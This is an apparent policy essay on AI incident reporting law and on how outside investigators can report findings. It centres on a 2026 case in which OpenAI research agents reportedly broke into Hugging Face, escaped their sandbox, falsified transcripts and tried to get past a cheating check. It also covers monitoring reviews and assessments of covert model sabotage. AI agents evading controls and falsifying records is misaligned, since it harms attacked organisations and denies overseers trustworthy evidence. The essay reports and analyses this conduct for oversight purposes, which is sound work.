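### The rules in July 2026 and the Hugging Face attack

California's law is the hardest to apply. The attack didn't kill or injure anyone and caused limited financial harm, so it could only have fallen into the deception category, which has several conditions.

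OpenAI probably used a frontier model. Its account of the incident describes the main model as a research system for internal use, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't specify exactly how much computing went into training it. Keeping the model private doesn't exempt it from the law.

The evidence of deception became much stronger in August, when METR described the falsified transcripts and the agents' attempts to get past a check for cheating. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than its staff, though this seems weak because a developer's automated checks are part of its controls. A better argument would be that the check the agents tried to get past did not exist, since it is hard to subvert a control that isn't there. But the agents also falsified real records, which anyone investigating them would need to rely on.

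The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception.

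The hardest requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the incident far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, but they wrote before METR described about 700 agents attacking together and before OpenAI outlined how agents had taken over its research cluster. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. Even so, the state would have to show that this behaviour could foreseeably lead to harm on an enormous scale. OpenAI's argument for not reporting was reasonable in July but weaker by the end of August.

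California's officials have taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke 16 days before METR's report came out. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every AI company's cybersecurity incidents reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, complained that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

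The EU's reporting duty was in force, but it may not have applied either. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, which would probably cover the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in a paper on the attack, so the EU's best case would rest on the small share of agents that ran on it. The Commission would also need to show serious harm of a kind the Act lists, perhaps loss of personal data or damage to property. If it could, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI recognised its agents' role.

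| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Report it would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force; the state decided it did not apply | Four-item notice to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August |
| New York | Not yet in force | None |
| Illinois | Signed but not yet in force | None |
| EU | In force but not yet enforceable; application doubtful | First report to the AI Office by 25 July, with a root-cause analysis later |
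| SEC rules | OpenAI was not listed | None |

The rules therefore did not clearly require OpenAI to report anything. A notice to California would have had to include less information than OpenAI published in its 21 July post. OpenAI did contact law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED, but it did so voluntarily. The new state laws will not make the reporting duty clearer in January, because they use California's definition. They will mainly give developers less time to decide whether that definition applies.

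Ordinary breach laws would not have filled the gap, because they generally require the company whose data was exposed to notify people. Here that company was Hugging Face, which did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch.

State attorneys general have better ways to obtain investigators' conclusions than the agencies that receive incident notices do. In a letter dated 4 August, several states gave OpenAI a list of the records that concerned them (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026). The list included everything relating to any internal investigation of the July intrusion and to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's models had accessed other systems without permission. A request that broad could well cover METR's private report.

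California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A lawsuit is a slow and adversarial way to get a report that officials might have read in August, but it lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53. OpenAI may still claim legal privilege over some of the material.

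### Proposed laws and voluntary promises

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and later SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener is running for Congress and has an obvious interest in being proved right, but his claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits.

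OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to set stricter cybersecurity requirements and to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation. Monitoring would help developers notice more incidents, but it would produce few extra reports unless California also widened its definition of an incident.

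No federal law requires a developer to report an incident like July's. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told the New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express republished, that he could not be sure the attack was unprecedented because reporting was still voluntary. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, two bipartisan bills on independent oversight and on shutting down dangerous models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have a separate bill. All three bills are still proposals.

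The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations, groups of technical experts that would judge whether a developer's safety framework kept catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the bill would create a market for outside expertise, as financial auditing did, and that insurers could eventually rely on the results. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that supports the bill. He and Hadfield write that the public knows about the summer's hacking only because the companies involved chose to disclose it. That is true of Anthropic's incidents, but Hugging Face had announced its own break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The verification organisations would work more like auditors than accident investigators. They might gather the skills needed to investigate an incident,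 but Congress would still have to decide who could call them in and who would receive their findings.

Arnold wants a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. After an event in August, his institute, LawAI (2026), quoted him calling for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. In a later article, which Common Dreams summarised, he and Llerena proposed that investigations open only on clear triggers and stay within the incident that prompted them, with one agency in the lead and legal protection for confidential information. These limits answer some of the developers' likely objections, and a fixed trigger would also prevent officials from choosing cases for political reasons.

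A federal system could replace state reporting. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as California's, even if the developer no longer reports to the state. Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. Under the earlier Illinois text, the federal standard would also have to require independent audits. If the incident process that the White House is designing qualified, developers could meet California's requirement by reporting to the federal government, and California officials might receive fewer reports.

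The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide. The FTC can order companies to hand over documents and answer written questions, but the inquiry does not create a lasting duty to report. What the public learns will depend largely on what the FTC publishes.

Developers' other commitments are voluntary. The White House accord commits its signatories to using external auditors, but Tom's Guide points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that it has no deadlines and that Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign,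 so each has promised to warn others, but neither has to send them an investigator's report.

OpenAI's own reporting framework is also voluntary. OpenAI made six disclosures under it in September, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under the new system. The public learned of incidents that SB 53 would probably never have brought to light, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

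## How do other industries pass on what investigators find?

A company listed on a US stock exchange cannot decide what its financial auditor reports, and in some cases the auditor must notify the government within days. Bank examiners, accident investigators and nuclear inspectors also study confidential material inside companies, and each group has an established way to report its conclusions. In all four systems, serious problems have continued after someone found them, though for different reasons.

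### Financial audit and the one-day rule

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies when the accountants who audit a listed company come across signs of an illegal act. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably took place and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. The auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows about the act, unless it is clearly inconsequential.
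3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if three conditions hold: the act materially affects the accounts, managers and directors have not dealt with it in time, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion as a result.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its own report. An auditor that resigns instead must still send the report.

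Private parties cannot sue an auditor over the findings it sends to the SEC under these rules. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send them. The SEC keeps the reports confidential, as it does its own investigation files.

Few cases reach the SEC. It has received about five reports a year over 29 years, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025). The United States has several thousand listed companies, so roughly one in a thousand is the subject of a report in a typical year.

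*Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, records the accounting profession's explanation for this, which is that companies usually fix problems once the auditor raises them, so the later steps are unnecessary. The SEC agrees that the duty gives auditors leverage over managers. But auditors also have a commercial reason to avoid reporting a client, and some have given in to it. GAO counted 29 reports up to May 2003. In the same period the SEC brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, and it could pursue only the failures it discovered.

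The SEC used the reports it received. Of the 29 companies, eight had faced SEC action by May 2003 and ten were under active investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem. But the rule's effect depends on how willing the regulator is to enforce it. The SEC's accounting and auditing enforcement actions fell by 68% in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*.

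Under Section 10A, the auditor also works for the audit committee, which hires the auditor, sets its pay and resolves disagreements between the auditor and managers. The auditor cannot also sell the company services such as designing its financial systems, and its lead partner must step aside after five years. An AI developer could copy this part without a new law by having its board's safety committee choose and pay outside investigators.

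### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who also spend long periods looking at a company's internal records. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, send a bank written findings that it must act on, called "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". They also rate the bank and present the ratings to its board. If the weaknesses are serious enough, supervisors can escalate to an informal agreement with the bank and then to formal orders.

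Outsiders hear almost nothing of this. The findings remain the Federal Reserve's property, and *§ 261.20* of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits disclosing them without written permission from the Federal Reserve's general counsel, with an exception for a bank's own directors, officers and employees. The OCC (2019), which supervises national banks, warned that unauthorised disclosure of its findings could be a crime.

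Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology companies, shows that this system can fail even when the findings reach the board. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It relied on large uninsured deposits and held bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to take another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

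Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) reported in an account of its own supervision that the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

| Date | What supervisors told the bank | Position when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors on demand | All six open |
| May 2022 | Urgent findings that the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit were ineffective | All three open |
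| July 2022 | Ratings presented to the board, with governance "Deficient" | Resulting agreement still in draft |
| November 2022 | First formal finding on interest-rate risk | Open, with a planned downgrade unfinished |

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, before making that last finding, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also records that managers had not given the full board adequate information about risks, so the directors needed an outside source. Supervisors told them in May 2022 that they were not doing their job, and the bank collapsed just over nine months later.

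Informing a board may not be enough, because directors who have failed to oversee managers may also fail to act on criticism of themselves. Someone else then has to make them act. At Silicon Valley Bank, that was the job of the bank's supervisors, who moved too slowly. In late 2021 they considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided they lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old.

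An older study of 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 suggests that the delay was not unusual. In it, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted on them in time. Both cases cover only failed banks. A bank that fixes a weakness after a confidential warning never becomes a case study, so the system probably works better than its failures suggest.

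The Federal Reserve has received two explanations of the delay. Its own staff, none of whom had directly supervised the bank, wrote the 2023 review in under seven weeks. They partly blamed looser rules after 2018 and pressure on supervisors to reduce the burden on banks. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced preliminary findings from an outside firm, Starling Advisory Group. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed confusion over who could make risky decisions and a culture of avoiding them, and did not think the 2018 changes had caused the delay.

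The outside review also has an independence problem. Bowman had voted for the looser rules, and in a letter published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, three senators wrote that the review might be an attempt to shift blame away from those rules. Elizabeth Warren, one of the three, also objected to the firm's connections to a former vice chair whose conduct was in question. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman announced the findings. Regulators who investigate themselves face the same questions as OpenAI about who chose the investigators and who controls publication.

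The Federal Reserve's own list of findings on the bank includes six on liquidity and one on interest-rate risk. Yet Bowman said in October that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 had addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. She may have meant that these seven findings concerned plans and models rather than the amount of money at risk, which is a fair criticism of them.

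Both reviews found that supervisors had the information and did not use it quickly, which is the point most relevant to AI. The Federal Reserve has since started monthly reports in which examiners can take concerns directly to senior supervisors. It is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). These changes address the confusion over authority, but another change may work against them. Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* describes a plan to withdraw warnings about procedures and controls that do not threaten a bank's finances. The May 2022 findings about the board were largely of that kind, and they were among the most important the bank ever received.

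The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the public saw the findings only after the failure, when the Fed made an exception to its usual secrecy. Banks have a decent claim to that secrecy, because news that examiners distrust a bank can start a run that destroys it. AI developers have a much weaker claim to it. Publishing a finding that a developer monitors its agents badly may embarrass the company or help an attacker, but it won't make the agents harder to control.

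### Accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents in the United States, as well as serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It has about 400 staff and no regulatory power. Its job is to establish the cause of an accident and recommend changes to whoever can make them.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, grounded similar aircraft the next day. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took charge of the evidence and brought in Boeing, the airline and others as "parties", organisations that lend technical experts to an investigation. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and their experts work under NTSB staff.

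Within about a month, the NTSB published a preliminary report saying that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place appeared to be missing. In March its chair told the Senate that Boeing had not supplied the names of the workers involved, and the company supplied them soon afterwards. In June, after Boeing gave reporters details that the NTSB had not released, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information. In its final conclusions a year later, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and criticised the FAA's oversight.

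Parties to an NTSB investigation help establish the facts, but they do not write the analysis or decide the cause. They can submit their own view of the cause, which the NTSB places in a public file. A similar file for AI investigations would let developers correct errors, as OpenAI did with METR's drafts, while showing readers where the developers had objected.

Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages, but under the NTSB's rules this covers only the board's conclusions, not its investigators' factual reports. Victims of the panel failure could therefore use the evidence about the bolts, but they would have to persuade a court themselves that Boeing was to blame. The law also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A similar rule might suit an agent's chain of thought,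 with investigators choosing which passages to publish instead of the developer limiting them to thirty.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and counts over 80% of them as adopted, which is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone to act. Publicity helps, and so does a rule that the US transportation secretary must answer each recommendation within 90 days. But the NTSB decides what counts as adoption and accepts alternative remedies, and the figure includes recommendations adopted only after very long delays. The NTSB began calling for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Railways finished installing them across the required network in 2020, after another fatal collision had led Congress to make them compulsory.

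### Nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff borrowed from other companies. The team watches people at work, interviews them and compares what it finds with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive.

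Chief executives also learn at industry meetings how their plants compare with others, which can be humiliating for those at the bottom. A poor rating can also raise a company's premiums at the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its nuclear members to belong to INPO. The companies have a strong common interest in preventing accidents, because under federal law every reactor operator may have to contribute to damages from a major accident at any reactor.

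The public does not see the ratings. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can read INPO's evaluations, but INPO controls their circulation. A campaign group asked the NRC for incident reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise be less willing to share such material.

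US plants have improved since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Average output rose from under 60% of the maximum possible to about 90%. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies had commercial reasons to run their plants better.

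INPO's private warnings about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had much more effect after the regulator, the NRC, closed it. INPO had complained about standards there for several years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not done enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then bluntly told the company that its senior managers were at fault, and its two top executives left within months.

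Private inspection also misses problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid. The damage had taken years to develop, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

| System | Who hears the conclusions | What the public sees | Who can force a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Managers, audit committee, board, then the SEC | The audit opinion, but not the Section 10A report | SEC |
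| Bank supervision | Managers and board; examiners already work for the regulator | Almost nothing, apart from final formal orders | Bank regulators |
| Accident investigation | Everyone | Cause, evidence and recommendations | FAA and other regulators, but not the NTSB |
| Nuclear power | Chief executive; NRC staff can read evaluations | Almost nothing | NRC, with some pressure from insurers and other companies |

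### What would carry over to AI

All four systems rely on somebody who can stop the company from operating normally. A company without audited accounts cannot stay listed, a bank can lose its charter, the FAA can ground aircraft, and the NRC can close nuclear plants. An AI developer needs no licence to train a model. If METR had concluded in August that OpenAI should not resume training, METR could have said so publicly, but OpenAI could still have resumed.

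The European Union comes closest to such a power, because the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. That would not have helped much in July, when nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never put on the market. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release, so the best available substitute for a licence may be a company's own oversight body. It is therefore more important for investigators to reach that body, but outsiders have few other options if it does nothing.

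The Section 10A sequence would still be useful without a licence. An investigator would report to managers and the board's safety committee, then to a public authority if they did not act by a fixed date. Lawmakers would have to replace the trigger, though, because Section 10A begins with a likely illegal act, and most of what METR found was alarming but not clearly unlawful. A severity threshold would fit better, perhaps one that includes any case in which agents tamper with the records that investigators depend on.

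The INPO model is harder to apply to AI because there are only a few developers. INPO can compare dozens of plants that do similar work and whose owners mostly don't compete for the same customers. With five competing AI developers, each could probably guess whose incident lay behind an anonymous lesson. They also lack the shared liability that makes one nuclear company care about another's safety. An insurer could create some of that pressure by charging developers more if their controls are poor, but it would need enough claims to price the risk, and so far there have been few.

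The small number of AI developers also makes investigators more vulnerable to retaliation. A large accounting firm that reports one client to the SEC still has hundreds of others, but an AI investigator that angers one of the five biggest developers may lose a fifth of its possible work. AI investigators therefore need more protection than accounting firms do.

The speed of AI development is another difficulty, though people can overstate it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A late finding about an aircraft can still save lives because aircraft stay in service for decades,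 but an NTSB-style final report that took 18 months could describe an AI model nobody uses any more.

But some conclusions still apply after the model is replaced. OpenAI's responders found the message board in June but failed to pass on what it meant, and a new model would not fix that. The NTSB publishes the basic facts within a month or so and the cause later, which would suit AI incidents well. It also makes urgent recommendations before finishing an investigation when it sees an immediate danger, and AI investigators could do the same.

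In July 2026, three US bank regulators described procedures for protecting banks' most sensitive material, such as reading it at the bank rather than copying it to government systems (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). They also promised to warn banks within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevented it. METR's team similarly read OpenAI's transcripts in OpenAI's offices. Officials could also read AI companies' records on site, which would partly address the worry that a government archive of attack methods would attract spies.

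### Proposals for a public investigation agency

Two years before the Hugging Face incident, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) called for an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. Dixon and Frase wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The agency would be part of a wider system that took mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and organisations, and reports from members of the public.

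The proposal draws on other industries. Healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transport had investigative boards whose findings led to safety rules. The proposal also examines the AI Incident Database, where volunteers had collected 2,813 reports of 547 incidents by September 2023. The database depends on press coverage, so it could hardly have picked up agents leaving one another messages inside OpenAI in May 2026.

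The case for an agency has become stronger since then. But Dixon and Frase's general description of an AI incident, like the OECD's, requires actual harm, so it would be too narrow as a trigger for investigations. The NTSB can investigate near misses as well as crashes, and an AI agency would need to be able to investigate near misses too.

It would also face the lack of expertise in government that Arnold and Llerena acknowledge. To address this, a small agency could adapt the NTSB's party system, borrowing engineers from the developer and researchers from groups such as METR while keeping control of the evidence and the final judgment. Borrowed engineers may protect their employer, as critics of the NTSB's system have long objected. The risk would be greater in AI, where an agency might have few experts of its own who could notice this.

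The United States tried something similar for computer security in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an order from President Biden. Its members came from government and industry. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. It still produced a useful third report, in April 2024, on how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

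The board also found that Microsoft had left a mistaken explanation uncorrected. In September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. It later told the board that it had no evidence for part of that account, but it didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. This is some of the best evidence that a public investigator can improve on a company's own report, even without legal force.

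The board had weaknesses from the start. Some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors or customers and had to stand aside from parts of its work. Biden's order had directed it to look first at the SolarWinds attack, but the department gave it a different subject, and it never published a review of SolarWinds. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, which was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated US telephone companies.

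An AI agency should therefore have its powers and its members' terms written into law, so that a new administration could not end an inquiry just by issuing a memo. Even a law gives limited protection. NTSB members have fixed terms under federal law, but President Trump removed the agency's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. The NTSB continued its investigations without him, whereas a board that existed only by executive order could not have continued after losing all its members.

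Brundage and colleagues prefer to build up private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on government expertise. Auditors would give full reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while everyone else would see summaries or redacted versions. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that might do such audits, so they have an interest in the outcome. Even so, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer.

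Private auditors could probably start sooner than a new agency, and regular audits would help them know each developer better than an investigator who arrives after an accident. But a developer could still refuse to let them examine an incident, or agree only on its own terms, unless the law gave auditors a right of access.

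## What terms let investigators take their conclusions outside the developer?

Without a legal right of access, outside investigators have only the rights that a developer gives them by contract. Developers have usually granted access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026. The terms that became public later that year vary a great deal and did not improve steadily. For example, METR was freer to write about OpenAI in a report it published in May than it was to write about a review that began in July.

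None of the terms made public in 2026 gives investigators a right to take their conclusions to the developer's board or to a regulator. A listed company's financial auditor is sometimes required to do this. Directors and officials can read whatever investigators publish, so for now the right to publish is the surest way for conclusions to reach them.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before publishing its May report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating developers. Each developer then approved which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which covered all four. The developers had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

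Some of METR's earlier contracts required it to submit whole reports for approval. Under the new arrangement, a developer could keep a fact secret but could not decide how METR summarized the evidence. This is an improvement because a company that can veto a whole report can also bargain over its conclusions.

METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The pilot's biggest weakness was that each developer could leave silently until it approved the use of its confidential information. The report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer joined, saw its private report and dropped out. METR could fix this by announcing the participants before the work starts, so outsiders would notice a withdrawal. Some developers might then refuse to join, but these four now know what to expect from the process.

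Readers also learned little about redactions. METR mentioned them only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying where. It had a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. So the statement at the top of the report that no important information was missing did not rule out other omissions.

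METR said more about redactions when a developer showed it a finished document. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its public review covered what Anthropic had cut from the published version. Readers could then rely on a reviewer who had seen the redacted passages. But Anthropic had decided what went into the report, and an incident investigator needs to look for things the developer has not written down.

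### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

The terms for sharing their conclusions were much tighter, according to the news outlet CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. They also said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI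 monitoring system*.

A short summary is easy to defend here because a detailed description of a monitor could help an agent or an attacker avoid it. The ban on disclosing redactions is much harder to defend, since saying that OpenAI had removed a passage would not help anyone avoid the monitor. Without that disclosure, readers cannot tell a complete summary from a heavily cut one. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, METR had secured the right to describe its terms and could have warned readers about important cuts.

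The security risk also doesn't justify keeping the long report from OpenAI's directors, who could have read all 61 pages without publishing any of them. But no published term required OpenAI to show them the report.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company and wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, quotes two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI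 denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days after that first date, Anthropic announced terms with METR that came close to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the hidden information. Tom's Guide noted that METR had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 a month earlier under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

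According to CNA, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of the model). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead describes these as material Anthropic can ask METR to remove. The difference matters because an investigator who has seen a document can judge whether leaving it out makes the findings misleading.

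METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has created three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic's reason for this tier is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. Technical errors are a reasonable concern, but a comment period would catch them. The tier also gives a new evaluator an incentive to please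 Anthropic, which can block its first report and will then decide whether to move it up a tier.

METR has also been examining the three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. If that inquiry falls under the October terms, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Embedding investigators at a developer would also save time after a new incident. METR and Redwood reached OpenAI nine days after the company traced the July attack to its own agents, while an embedded team could request logs the same day.

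### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
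| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. It is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, each listing the questions Apollo could not assess. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the main conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check them. This is a clear improvement on the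 monitoring review.

Under a less familiar condition, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, and the refusal would look suspicious. The rule protects OpenAI against one employee's faulty memory, but it would be most restrictive in an incident inquiry. For example, investigators would learn why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July mostly from the people who made the decision, and the reason may not appear in any log.

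Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the agreements because OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Choosing the interviewees is the more serious problem, because investigators can work around a veto on a colleague but cannot easily find out about a warning if they cannot interview the only person who heard it.

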